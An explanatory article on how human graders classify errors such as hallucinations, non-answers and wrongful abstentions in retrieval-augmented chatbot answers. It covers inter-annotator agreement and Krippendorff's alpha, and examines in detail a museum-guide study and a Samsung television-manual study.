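# How human graders classify errors in chatbot answers drawn from a retrieved passage

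## How graders judge an answer against a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds a piece of text, such as a section of a product manual, and a language model uses it to answer a question. Companies want this method for customer support, and researchers have tried it in medicine and law, because the model can use documents it wasn't trained on. Some answers still contain invented details, miss the question, or cover only half of it. Others report that no information is available when the text contains it. To learn which of these errors a chatbot makes, and how often, researchers ask people to read and label its answers.

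*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the method. Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the system computes its embedding, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings (five, in the paper's example) and pastes them into the prompt with the question. These chunks are the retrieved passage. The language model then writes its answer from the prompt, but the procedure doesn't force it to stay within the passage, so the answer can include facts or guesses from its training.

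A grader sees the question, the retrieved passage and the answer. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students in linguistics to grade a chatbot that answers questions about a Samsung television from its user manual. They gave the graders slides that explained how the chatbot works, defined eight labels, and included an instruction to judge only the answers, even when the questions were vague or ungrammatical. The graders had to compare each answer carefully with a section of the manual, which required no knowledge of televisions.

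### Faithful, true and useful

An answer is faithful if the retrieved passage supports everything in it. A faithful answer can still be false, because the passage may contain mistakes or be out of date. An answer can also be faithful and true but not help the person who asked.

Take an invented case. The owner of a coffee machine asks how often to descale it. The retrieved passage reads: "Descale the machine every three months. Use only the supplied tablets." Since printing the manual, the manufacturer has found that three months is too long and that the machine needs descaling every month. Four possible replies come out like this:

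| Reply | Faithful to the passage? | True? | Addresses the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every three months." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Every month." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Use only the supplied tablets." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Every six months." | No | No | Yes |

A grader who has only the passage will accept "Every three months" and mark "Every month" as a hallucination (content the passage does not support), even though "Every month" would be the better answer for the owner.

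Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a dataset that labels faithfulness and truth separately. One group of annotators marked each sentence of an answer as faithful or unfaithful to the supporting documents. A separate annotator then used web searches and reference works to judge whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason. A sentence can receive any combination of the two labels, including unfaithful but true. Judging truth takes extra time and requires outside sources, which is a practical reason for studies of manual-based chatbots to judge only faithfulness.

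Graders can disagree about whether an answer is faithful to the same passage, depending on how much inference they allow. Ma and colleagues give the example of someone who asks when Orwell wrote the novel *1984*. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer is that Orwell wrote it that year. Ma and colleagues say he wrote it in 1948, and they attribute the error to relying too heavily on an accurate but misleading source. A stricter grader could call the answer unfaithful because a publication date does not support a claim about when the book was written.

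Graders can agree closely when they score only faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts independently scored 50 answers against their passages, and their scores correlated at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Usefulness seems to be separate from faithfulness. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a system in commercial use, three annotators rated 100 replies from 1 to 5 on several scales. The average was 4.78 for faithfulness but 4.18 for relevance to the question. The scales may not be strictly comparable, but the gap fits the idea that a reply can be faithful to its passage without giving people what they asked for.

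Lists of error labels tend to mix these tests. In the list that Lewis and colleagues used, "hallucination" is a failure of faithfulness, while "non-answer" (a reply that does not address the question) and "partial answer" (one that covers only part of the question or omits something important) are failures of usefulness. None of the labels is specifically for false statements. If an answer invents a detail and also skips half the question, a grader who may give only one label has to decide which failure matters more.

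### When the passage lacks the answer

Retrieval often brings back the wrong text, and some questions have no answer anywhere in the document. When Lewis and colleagues checked a sample of questions from online shopping forums, they found that only 26% were answerable. A good chatbot therefore has to abstain sometimes, that is, reply that the answer is not available. Whether an abstention is an error depends on the passage:

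| | The reply gives an answer | The reply abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage has the answer** | Right, if the answer is faithful and complete | Error |
| **The passage lacks the answer** | Error: the content has no support | Right |

An off-topic reply neither answers the question nor abstains, so graders need a separate label for it, "non-answer."

Graders judge an answer against the retrieved passage, not the whole manual it came from. For example, the owner of a coffee machine might ask how to descale it, and the system might retrieve page 12 of the manual when the instructions are on page 40. If the model abstains, the grader marks the reply as correct because page 12 doesn't contain the answer, even though the owner still doesn't have one. The retrieval step caused this failure, and labels that describe only the reply won't show it.

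An answer that the passage lacks is harder to classify than the table suggests, because the answer may be true. *Sufficient Context* (2024) starts from much the same ideal, that a model should answer correctly when it can and otherwise abstain, and sorts replies into "correct", "abstain" and "hallucinate". It found that models often hallucinated when the retrieved text was insufficient, but also answered a large portion of such questions correctly. The study counts those correct answers as successes, but a grader who checks only against the passage would call them hallucinations.

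*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines the opposite problem, in which a passage contains a wrong answer. The experimenters give small language models five passages for each question. In one condition, three passages are good and two are irrelevant, and the model should answer. In another, the experimenters replace the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages contain no answer. Only abstention counts as correct in this condition. A model that repeats the planted error would pass a test of faithfulness alone, because the passage supports the error. To abstain, the model would usually have to detect a conflict with what it learned in training, which means using the kind of outside knowledge that a faithfulness test penalises. Researchers have to decide in advance whether graders should trust the passage. Trusting it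 is reasonable for a manufacturer's own manual, but much less so for text from the open web.

### Several graders, one label

Grading involves many judgement calls, so one person's labels may reflect that person's habits as much as the answers. Studies therefore give the same items to several graders and combine the results. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff sets out the conditions under which agreement shows that a new group with the same instructions would reach the same labels. The graders must work from the same written instructions and must not talk to each other about the task. Two graders may be too few to represent the range of people who will rely on the data. If graders discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, agreement goes up but no longer shows that a new group would reach the same labels. Agreement also doesn't prove that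 the labels are accurate, since all the graders can make the same mistake.

Studies usually combine labels by majority vote, so the final label is the one that more than half of the graders chose. Three graders always produce a majority if the only choices are "faithful" and "unfaithful". With eight choices, they can pick three different ones, and the study needs a further rule. *The Coverage Illusion* instead averaged the three scores, which is possible with numerical ratings but not with labels such as "disfluent" and "partial answer".

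A vote also discards information, because an item on which the graders split two to one gets the same kind of label as one on which they all agreed. Studies therefore report a measure of agreement alongside the final labels.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of items on which graders agree can greatly overstate their reliability when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein gives the example of annotators looking for mentions of renamed genes in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 qualify. Two annotators who each marked 200 items, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text. Similarly, if a chatbot rarely hallucinates, graders who label nearly everything "good" will agree most of the time, even if they never flag the same hallucination.

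Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

If the graders never disagree, alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as chance would have it, alpha is 0, and if they disagree more often than that, it is negative. *COSI-230B IAA III* (2025), a course lecture, works through a case small enough to check by hand, with three graders who label four items as positive or negative:

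| Item | Jin | Maya | Sam | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 3 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Three graders form three pairs on each of the four items, which makes twelve pairs. Every pair agrees on items 1 and 3, while two of the three pairs disagree on each of items 2 and 4, so the observed disagreement is 4/12, or 1/3. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twelve differ. Six labels are positive and six are negative, so after the first draw, six of the remaining eleven differ from it, giving a probability of 6/11, or about 0.545. Alpha is 1 − (1/3 ÷ 6/11), or about 0.389. Agreement is therefore closer to chance than to perfect agreement, even though every item has a clear majority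 label.

The correction for chance agreement is harsher when most labels fall in one category. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, but 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, so chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, and alpha is only 0.095. Skewed labels can also give good graders a low alpha. The faithfulness ratings in *The Coverage Illusion* were so close to the top of the scale that they barely varied. Expected disagreement is then tiny, so a few stray ratings can lower alpha a lot.

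The commonly used thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha come from his textbook *Content Analysis*. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator*, summarise the 2019 edition: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything below 0.67 is poor. These cutoffs are conventions and do not follow from the formula.

Alpha also depends on how much weight each disagreement gets. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses*, which uses nearly the same cut-offs, coders agreed in 83% of theses on whether the student had reported an effect size, and alpha was 0.66. They agreed only 45.8% of the time on how many results bore on the main hypothesis, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.68, probably because alpha for numerical data gives less weight to disagreements between close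 numbers. Error labels are categories, and the standard form of alpha for categories weights all disagreements equally, so a split between "good" and "hallucination" counts as much as a split between "non-answer" and "partial answer".

### An early taxonomy that proved hard to apply

Graders sometimes disagree because the list of errors is flawed, even if it looks sensible, and not because they are careless. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) drew up one of the first lists for chatbots that make small talk, which have no retrieved passage to answer from. They based much of it on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of what cooperative speakers do: give the right amount of information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. They combined the maxims with the scope of the error (a single utterance, a reply, the wider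 conversation or the world outside it) and added errors they had observed, which gave them 16 types.

Three annotators then labeled each of 580 faulty utterances with one error type. Their agreement averaged 0.239 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance and puts perfect agreement at 1. Agreement on the four broad scopes was only 0.400. Annotators most often confused "non-understanding" with "no relevance". In one example, a user asks about the system's hobby and the system asks when the user last took a trip. This is listed under "no relevance", but an annotator could just as well conclude that the system had not understood the question. Higashinaka and colleagues pointed out that Grice never claimed his maxims were mutually exclusive, and that one utterance may break several at once, while their annotators had to pick one type. When they merged the types based on the maxims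 into one, kappa rose to 0.358.

Six years later, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, tested the old list again and found agreement of 0.186 between two experts and 0.206 among ten crowd workers. With a revised list, agreement on the same utterances rose to 0.567 and 0.488, although the list had 17 error types, one more than before. Annotators could give an utterance several labels with either list in this comparison, so the gain came from the categories. Annotators now reliably applied "ignore question" to many utterances that had previously been labeled "non-understanding" or "unclear intention". To apply that label, an annotator checks whether the reply contains the kind of answer the question calls for, and no longer has to guess what the system understood.

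## The museum guide study: seven errors ranked by severity

When a reply contains several errors, graders can give it a single label by ranking the errors and recording only the worst. Lewis and White (2023) did this in *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation* for a virtual guide at the Center of Science and Industry, a science museum in Columbus, Ohio. Two years later, they and four colleagues used a revised list of errors to study the television manual chatbot.

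The guide is an avatar on a screen at a linguistics laboratory inside the museum. Its first version matched each question to one of about 130 stock questions and gave the scripted answer to that stock question. When 118 visitors tried the avatar in 2021, it gave high-quality responses about half the time, as Bloomquist reports in *The Impact of a Conversational Agent Avatar* (2025).

Lewis and White wanted to replace the script with a retrieved passage and a language model. They considered ChatGPT too likely to say something untrue or offensive to put in front of visitors, so they used it to train a smaller model, a method called knowledge distillation. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) rewrite old conversations with the avatar and make up new ones, then trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on the results. They tested only how well the model wrote replies and assumed that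 retrieval would always find the right passage.

They graded the replies with seven error labels, ranked from most to least severe:

| Rank | Label | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toxic/questionable language | Potentially offensive language |
| 2 | Hallucination | Untrue information |
| 3 | Unfaithful | True information that the document does not support |
| 4 | Non-answer | No direct answer to the visitor's question |
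| 5 | Out of domain | Information from outside the documents and the museum setting |
| 6 | Repetition | Repeated words or phrases |
| 7 | Wrong passage | Information from a passage that the model was not given |

The list has no label for abstentions. If the passage lacks the answer and the guide says it doesn't know, a grader could call the reply good, because abstaining was right, or a non-answer, because the visitor got no direct answer. The television manual study used two separate labels for abstentions.

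None of the graded replies was toxic, but the conversations contained no deliberate provocation. In separate tests, Lewis and White tried to provoke toxic replies over several turns. Three strategies worked on ChatGPT in 45 of 60 attempts and on T5 in only 3. T5 failed in a different way, repeating the user's toxic content in 18 of 20 attempts.

### Untrue or only unsupported

Lewis and White use "hallucination" only for untrue content and call additions "unfaithful" when they are true but the passage doesn't support them. In one example, a visitor asks about the other displays in a dinosaur exhibit, but the passage describes only a mechanical T. rex. ChatGPT added a life-size Stegosaurus skeleton and a display about eggs and nests, which the graders marked as a hallucination. In another, the passage explains that sign languages have systematic rules of grammar and syntax. ChatGPT added that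 scientists have learned a lot about how the brain processes language, which the graders marked as unfaithful because it is true.

Graders can miss small additions. In the sign language example, they found no error in a T5 reply that mentions that sign languages have their own vocabulary, although this isn't in the passage.

Graders need outside sources to tell true additions from false ones. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students compare each sentence of a summary with its source document. If the document didn't support a sentence, the students searched the web. They had to cite a reliable page before labeling the sentence "Out-Dependent", which means that the document supports it only in combination with outside knowledge. About 9% of sentences received this label. Lewis and White describe no similar check of whether an addition was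 true.

Researchers also disagree about whether true additions are errors at all. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) argues that they are acceptable if they improve a summary. But in its tests of the summarization models of the time, over 90% of the information they added from outside the document was wrong. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, because language models often get details wrong and their knowledge can be out of date. It adds an extra label to those that may be true so that other researchers can apply a looser standard.

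In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators check sentences against the text without judging whether they are true. They distinguish sentences that the text contradicts from sentences that it doesn't mention, but count both as unfaithful. The verdict can depend on the definition used. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares instructions for automated graders that check answers against a reference answer. One version counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, while another requires a contradiction or a specific detail that is verifiably false.

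### The more severe label wins

Lewis and White graded the replies themselves, and applied the ranking twice. Each of them gave a reply only the label of its most severe error. If their labels differed, the more severe one became final. Five invented replies, graded by two people, show the effect:

| What is wrong with the reply | Grader A | Grader B | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invents an exhibit and repeats a sentence | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
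| It adds a true fact from outside the passage and doesn't answer the question | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| It adds a detail that A thinks is true and B thinks is false | Unfaithful | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| It adds a false detail that B overlooks | Hallucination | Good | Hallucination |
| It repeats a phrase, which B considers harmless | Repetition | Good | Repetition |

Each grader found two hallucinations, but the final column has three because one grader's vote is enough. Grader B accepted two replies as good, but the final column has none. The final column also undercounts milder errors. Two replies contain a repetition but only one gets that label, and the non-answer label doesn't appear at all. Similarly, in the study itself, the few out-of-domain replies all contained a worse error too, so that label is missing from the results.

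The rule makes sense if missing a falsehood is worse than raising a false alarm, as it may well be in a museum, but it leaves some final labels dependent on one person's judgement. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained annotators of long texts were correct about 77% of the time individually, but 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Niu and colleagues also had two annotators per reply, and sent the reply for a third review if the two differed considerably.

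### Fewer hallucinations, more non-answers

The study compared four systems at the same 100 points in conversations between a visitor and the guide. "Vanilla" ChatGPT received the passage, the conversation so far and a request to continue it. "Prompted" ChatGPT also received instructions to be brief, use language suitable for children, avoid copying the text and name its source. The other two systems were T5 models that differed in their training data. For the "semi-cleaned" model, Lewis and White used ChatGPT to look for the source of guide replies that cited none, and deleted or replaced about 200 that had no basis in the documents. For the "cleaned" model, they also checked the existing citations and removed or corrected about 600 more.

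Lewis and White graded blind, without knowing which system had written a reply. They agreed on 91% of the labels, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.873, above the usual 0.80 threshold. They had also written the list and built the T5 models, however, so two newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less. The final labels, per 100 replies, were:

| System | Good | Hallucination | Unfaithful | Non-answer | Repetition | Wrong passage |
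|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ChatGPT | 12 | 32 | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted ChatGPT | 19 | 34 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-cleaned T5 | 64 | 13 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleaned T5 | 67 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The cleaned T5 model gave 6 replies with untrue content, while prompted ChatGPT gave 34. The rule for disagreements can't plausibly explain this gap. With 91% agreement, the rule would have applied to about nine labels per system if disagreements were spread evenly, and some of those would not have involved hallucination. One likely reason is that T5's replies were much closer to the wording of the passage. They scored 0.639 against the original passages on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1, while prompted ChatGPT's scored 0.151.

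ChatGPT's disadvantage can look much smaller if true additions to the passage are acceptable. By the study's standard, 19 of prompted ChatGPT's replies were good, against 67 for the cleaned T5. Counting "unfaithful" replies as good would raise the totals to at most 62 and 73, because an "unfaithful" reply may also contain a milder error that the labels don't record.

The T5 models hallucinated less than ChatGPT but gave more non-answers and repeated themselves more. Lewis and White attribute this to ChatGPT's greater fluency, and suggest that more training dialogues might narrow the gap. But the ranking exaggerates the difference, at least for non-answers. A reply could be labelled a non-answer only if neither grader found a hallucination or an unfaithful addition in it. Only 23 of prompted ChatGPT's 100 replies met this condition, and 3 of those (13%) were non-answers. For the cleaned T5,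 88 replies met it, and 11 of those (also about 13%) were non-answers. The table doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's other 77 replies also failed to answer the question.

The same problem affects repetition. Only 20 of prompted ChatGPT's replies were free of the higher-ranked errors, and finding no repetitions among them is weak evidence that ChatGPT repeats itself less than T5, which had 5 among 77.

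### Why small distilled models repeat themselves

Better evidence that small models are prone to repetition comes from a different task. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model.

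Their explanation starts from a choice between a step that makes progress and an easy one, such as restating a fact. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and restates something 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the useful step from four other candidates, it spreads the 70% over all five, leaving 14% for each. Restating, still at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so the student does it repeatedly. The model also assigns a higher probability to repetition as the text repeats.

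The T5 error was much milder. In the published example, the semi-cleaned model immediately repeats its claim that sign languages follow systematic rules even though people make them with their hands. The mechanism that Pipis and colleagues describe may contribute to such errors, but they did not test T5 or short answers. In the television manual study, Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that using T5-large had limited the museum guide's fluency and robustness.

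### Why the rates don't describe ordinary use

Lewis and White chose the 100 items to bring out differences between the systems. They used BLEU to compare prompted ChatGPT's and the cleaned T5's replies to each of 425 visitor turns in their development set, the data reserved for checking models during the work. They then graded the 100 pairs of replies with the least overlap in wording.

This selection leaves out pairs in which the two systems wrote nearly the same thing, and would usually have earned the same label. It probably also favors some errors over others. If ChatGPT embellishes an answer while T5 copies the passage, or T5 abstains while ChatGPT answers at length, the replies share few words and the pair is likely to be selected. Lewis and White suspected that their sorting had selected disproportionately many wrong-passage cases, which they attributed partly to noise in the data.

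Across the full set of 425 pairs, prompted ChatGPT hallucinated in at least 34 replies (8%) and the cleaned T5 in at least 6 (1.4%). The 325 ungraded pairs could contain many more hallucinations or almost none.

The instructions also matter. Neither version of ChatGPT was explicitly told to use only the passage, although the prompted version had to name its source. Niu and colleagues did tell their models to answer only from the retrieved passages, and they didn't select questions on which the models differed. Their annotators found hallucinations, including additions that may have been true, in 75 of 989 answers from a GPT-3.5-turbo model, or about 8%. In the museum study, the combined figure for "hallucination" and "unfaithful" was 77% for prompted ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the questions and graders differed, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to quote the museum figure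 as ChatGPT's general error rate.

Even a random sample of the 425 turns would not have represented real visitors, because ChatGPT had written or rewritten all the conversations. For the new ones, it played a seven-year-old and was told to ask questions the documents could answer. Real visitors mumble, talk over each other and ask about things no document covers. Lewis and colleagues later named the museum study's reliance on synthetic data as a limitation.

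Repeating the comparison with the same ChatGPT model is no longer practical, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo. The museum project has turned to mid-sized open models with retrieval, according to Ohio State University's *Ash Lewis on the COSI Virtual Museum Tour Guide*.

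## The television manual study: eight labels and how graders apply them

For the television chatbot, Lewis and colleagues replaced the museum guide's list with eight new labels. They also stopped grading the answers themselves and gave the job to three linguistics students, who were unpaid volunteers. The slides define each label in only a line or two, so much of what the labels mean in practice comes from the worked examples.

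The students read answers from seven versions of the chatbot. Two were general-purpose models without extra training, Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's stronger proprietary model GPT-4o. The other five were copies of the Llama model that Lewis and colleagues trained further on questions and answers about the television. For two of these, Llama answered human-written questions, and either the first author or GPT-4o corrected the answers. For another two, GPT-4o or Llama wrote both the questions and the answers from 208 sections of the manual. The last version was trained on the Llama-written pairs plus 100 examples in which the researchers swapped the right passage for a random one. These trained the model to say that it couldn't find an answer while still naming what the user had asked about. One example answer is an apology for finding nothing in the section provided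 about how to select Dynamic mode.

### Questions from the manual and from a forum

Both sets of questions come from *Question Answering over Electronic Devices* (Nandy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). For the first set, three annotators divided a Samsung television manual among themselves, wrote questions about each section and marked the sentences that answered them. About half of the 950 questions are how-to questions, and 30% are rewordings of others in the set. Lewis and colleagues, who call this set crowdsourced, used 684 of the questions: 534 for training, 100 for development and 50 for the final test.

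The second set contains 3,000 questions from Amazon's pages for Samsung televisions. People who write questions with the manual open nearly always ask something it can answer, but shoppers don't have it in front of them, and one asked about the return policy. Lewis and colleagues drew 200 of these questions at random, 100 for development and 100 for testing.

Lewis and colleagues judged only 26% of the development questions answerable. Nandy and colleagues had earlier asked annotators to check all 3,000 questions against the manual, and the annotators certified 1,028, or 34%. If 34% is the true rate, a random sample of 100 would give 26% or lower about one time in twenty, so chance is a possible but weak explanation for the difference. Lewis and colleagues may have been stricter, or they may have judged each question against one section rather than the whole manual. They could not compare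 their judgements directly with the earlier ones, which did not seem to be public.

People or GPT-4o chose the passages in this study, rather than a search engine. For the questions written from the manual, the chatbot received the section that the annotator had been reading, after the first author had corrected many wrong section references. For the forum questions, the researchers gave GPT-4o the entire manual and asked it to pick the most relevant section. Sometimes the manual had no relevant section. When one shopper asked how many inches the television sticks out from the wall, for example, GPT-4o picked a section about anti-theft locks. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a proper retrieval model would have been more realistic. Poor matches mattered little, though, because the forum questions were meant to show what a chatbot does when it has no answer to give.

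The researchers also gave the chatbot whole sections instead of the short stretches of text that the original data pointed to. A longer passage supports more of an answer's statements, so graders count fewer of them as hallucinations, but it also contains more information that the answer can leave out.

### The eight labels

The labels came from the authors' analysis of answers to the development questions, so they describe errors that these chatbots actually made on this manual. For example, the list has no label for offensive language, which comes first in the museum list.

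"IDK" in the table stands for "I don't know" and marks the two labels for abstentions.

| Label | Meaning on the graders' slides | Wording in the paper, where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The reply has information that doesn't come from the provided passage | The information is not in the manual |
| Non-answer | The reply doesn't answer the question | |
| Partial answer | The reply answers only part of the question | Also applies if the reply "omits important information" |
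| IDK – bad | The reply amounts to "I don't know", but the passage has the answer | |
| Disfluent | The reply has improper English, unnatural repetitions or misspellings | "Grammatical or fluency problems" |
| Other | The reply has an error that fits none of the other labels, which the grader explains in a note | |
| IDK – good | The reply amounts to "I don't know", and the passage lacks the answer | |
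| Good | The reply has no errors | |

A correct detail from another section of the manual counts as a hallucination under the slides' definition but not under the other one. The graders had the slides as their instructions, so they presumably labeled such details as hallucinations. The paper's abstract describes hallucination in a third way, as the generation of false information.

The difference over partial answers matters most for yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone asks whether a feature exists, and the passage says it does and explains how to turn it on. A bare "yes" answers the whole question, so a grader who follows the slides has no clear reason to mark it down. Under the paper's wording, the answer could count as partial because it leaves out the instructions.

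The slides also called for "one or more" labels per reply, but according to the paper, each grader assigned one. Lewis and colleagues wanted to catch even minor errors, so graders were to be strict and give an error label to anything that seemed "iffy" (partly good and partly bad). A grader who hesitates between "good" and "disfluent" should therefore choose "disfluent".

### Four replies about a smell

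The first worked example starts from an ungrammatical question, "Why the TV smells of plastic?" The passage comes from the troubleshooting part of the manual, under the heading "The TV smells of plastic". It consists of one sentence: "This smell is normal and will dissipate over time." The slides show four replies with their labels:

| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "The smell of plastic is normal and will dissipate over time." | Good |
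| "If the TV smells of plastic, you should contact customer service." | Hallucination |
| "The TV smells of plastic is normal and will go away over time." | Disfluent |
| The chatbot apologizes, isn't sure of the answer, and suggests checking the user manual | IDK – bad |

The good reply repeats the passage almost word for word. It doesn't literally answer the question, which asks why the television smells, because the passage gives no cause. A pedantic grader could therefore call it a non-answer and say the chatbot should have abstained. By marking the reply as good, Lewis and colleagues showed graders that a reply can count as an answer when it addresses the worry behind the question, in this case whether something is wrong with the television.

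According to the slides, the advice to contact customer service is a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. The label's definition doesn't mention contradiction, but the example still fits, since a reply that contradicts a passage must contain a claim that the passage doesn't support. As a result, the label covers two different faults. In this example, the passage contained the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. In other cases, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model makes one up. A developer would probably want to know which fault occurred, and the label alone doesn't show this.

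The verdict would be less clear if graders compared answers with the whole manual. Another section invites owners to request service if they have a problem with the television, so the manual does, in a general way, include advice to call Samsung.

The disfluent reply is correct and its meaning is clear, but the sentence has two main verbs. The chatbot seems to have used the section's heading, a full sentence, as the subject of another sentence. A person would have written "the smell of plastic" or "a TV that smells of plastic".

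The last reply abstains although the passage has the answer. It also suggests checking the user manual, which the chatbot is supposed to do for the user. That suggestion isn't in the passage either, yet Lewis and colleagues did not treat it as a hallucination. The customer service reply probably differs because it offers "contact customer service" as the solution to the smell, while "check the user manual" only accompanies an admission that the chatbot has no solution.

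### An antenna and a wall mount

In another example from the forum, someone asks whether the television has an antenna output and whether it has the VESA hole pattern for wall mounting. (VESA is an industry standard for the spacing of the screw holes on the back of a screen.) According to the passage, owners can connect an antenna cable but don't need to if they use a cable or satellite box. The passage doesn't mention wall mounting.

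| Antenna output | VESA holes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hallucination |
| Yes | The reply ignores this part | Partial answer |
| Yes | The reply explains that the passage doesn't mention them, so it can't answer | IDK – good |

Half of the first reply is right, but the other half is made up, and a single unsupported statement determines the label however much of the rest is correct.

The second reply gives all the relevant information in the passage. It counts as a partial answer only because it doesn't mention the VESA question. A reply can therefore be a partial answer even if it includes everything the chatbot could have found. The customer wouldn't know whether the chatbot had overlooked the second question or had found nothing about it.

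The third reply is the second with an added "I don't know" about the rest of the question, which changes its label from an error to an appropriate abstention. The label fits slightly awkwardly, because on the slides "IDK – good" is for a reply that is "basically" an "I don't know", and this one answers half of what the customer asked. Lewis and colleagues explain that it still contains an "I don't know" about the other half. "Good" would have been just as defensible, because the reply has no errors. The study's overall score adds the two labels together, so the choice doesn't affect it, but the count of appropriate abstentions includes some replies that partly answer the question.

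The slides have no example of the reverse case, in which the passage answers both questions but the reply answers one and wrongly says "I don't know" to the other. "Partial answer" fits because the reply answers only part of the question. The bad version of the "I don't know" label presumably fits too, if one such statement is enough for the good version. Graders had to decide for themselves how to label such replies.

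The slides don't discuss the fact that all three replies in this example agree that the television has an antenna *output*. The passage describes plugging an antenna cable into the television, which requires an input. An output would send the antenna signal on to another device, and nothing in the passage suggests that the television has one. A literal-minded grader could therefore mark all three replies as hallucinations. Lewis and colleagues treat this part of the reply as correct, probably because the shopper just wanted to know whether an antenna could be plugged in. They thus extend their tolerance of vague questions to an answer that repeats the customer's loose wording.

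### Non-answers and abstentions

The worked examples illustrate every label except "non-answer", for which graders had only the one-line definition. If graders took "does not answer the question" literally, they could apply the label to any abstention, which would make the two IDK labels pointless.

One of the questions written from the manual is about how to reach the accessibility menu and change the settings of Voice Guide, a feature that reads menus aloud. The passage lists eight steps, beginning with the HOME button. These invented replies show where the labels meet:

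| Invented reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You can change the speed of Voice Guide." | Non-answer | This is supported, but it doesn't explain how to reach the menu |
| "Press HOME, then go to Settings." | Partial answer | It gives the first steps and leaves out the rest |
| "I'm not sure how to do that." | IDK – bad | The passage has the steps |
| "This section doesn't mention Voice Guide." | IDK – bad, or hallucination | It is an abstention, but it also makes a false statement about the passage |

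The last row is hard to label because the chatbots in this study often abstained by describing the passage. When asked how far the television sticks out from the wall, one replied that the document doesn't give this distance and discusses only the installation of the anti-theft lock. The slides label this accurate reply "IDK – good". When such a description is wrong, the reply also fits the slides' definition of a hallucination, because it contains information that doesn't come from the passage. "IDK – bad" seems the better choice because it is more specific, but careful graders could disagree.

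Automatic grading can mark down even a reply that describes its passage correctly. Lewis and colleagues also used FactScore, a measure that has a language model split an answer into small factual claims and check each one against the passage. One chatbot correctly replied that its section covered only the power button, not turning on the television by voice. FactScore gave this reply 0.5 out of 1. The researchers therefore relied on the human labels instead of FactScore for the forum questions, most of which call for an abstention.

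A non-answer is probably worse for the customer than either kind of abstention. A customer who reads "I'm not sure" knows to look elsewhere, but one who reads that the speed of Voice Guide can be changed has to notice that this doesn't help, and may rephrase the question several times before giving up.

### True information from outside the passage

The reply that mentioned VESA holes that weren't in the passage may well have been true, since most flat televisions have them. The museum study has separate labels for true and untrue additions, so its graders would have had to decide which this was. The television graders didn't have to, which should help them agree, but it also means the hallucination figures can't be read as counts of false statements.

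Lewis and colleagues could also have used the answers that other shoppers had posted on the forum as a source of true information. An owner can measure how far a television sticks out from the wall, for example, even if the manual doesn't give the distance. The researchers decided not to rely on these answers because some could be wrong, some were opinions, and many had no counterpart in the manual.

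A strict rule is hard to apply to small additions, and the slides don't specify how much common sense an answer may contain. One borderline case is in the sample question and answer that the researchers included in the prompt when they had Llama and GPT-4o write answers. The question is where to find the guide to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. The sample answer correctly describes pressing the microphone button to bring up a "Using Bixby" button, but adds that clicking this is "for setup". According to the manual, the button opens a tutorial. Few customers would mind the difference, but a grader who followed the slides strictly would have to label it a hallucination.

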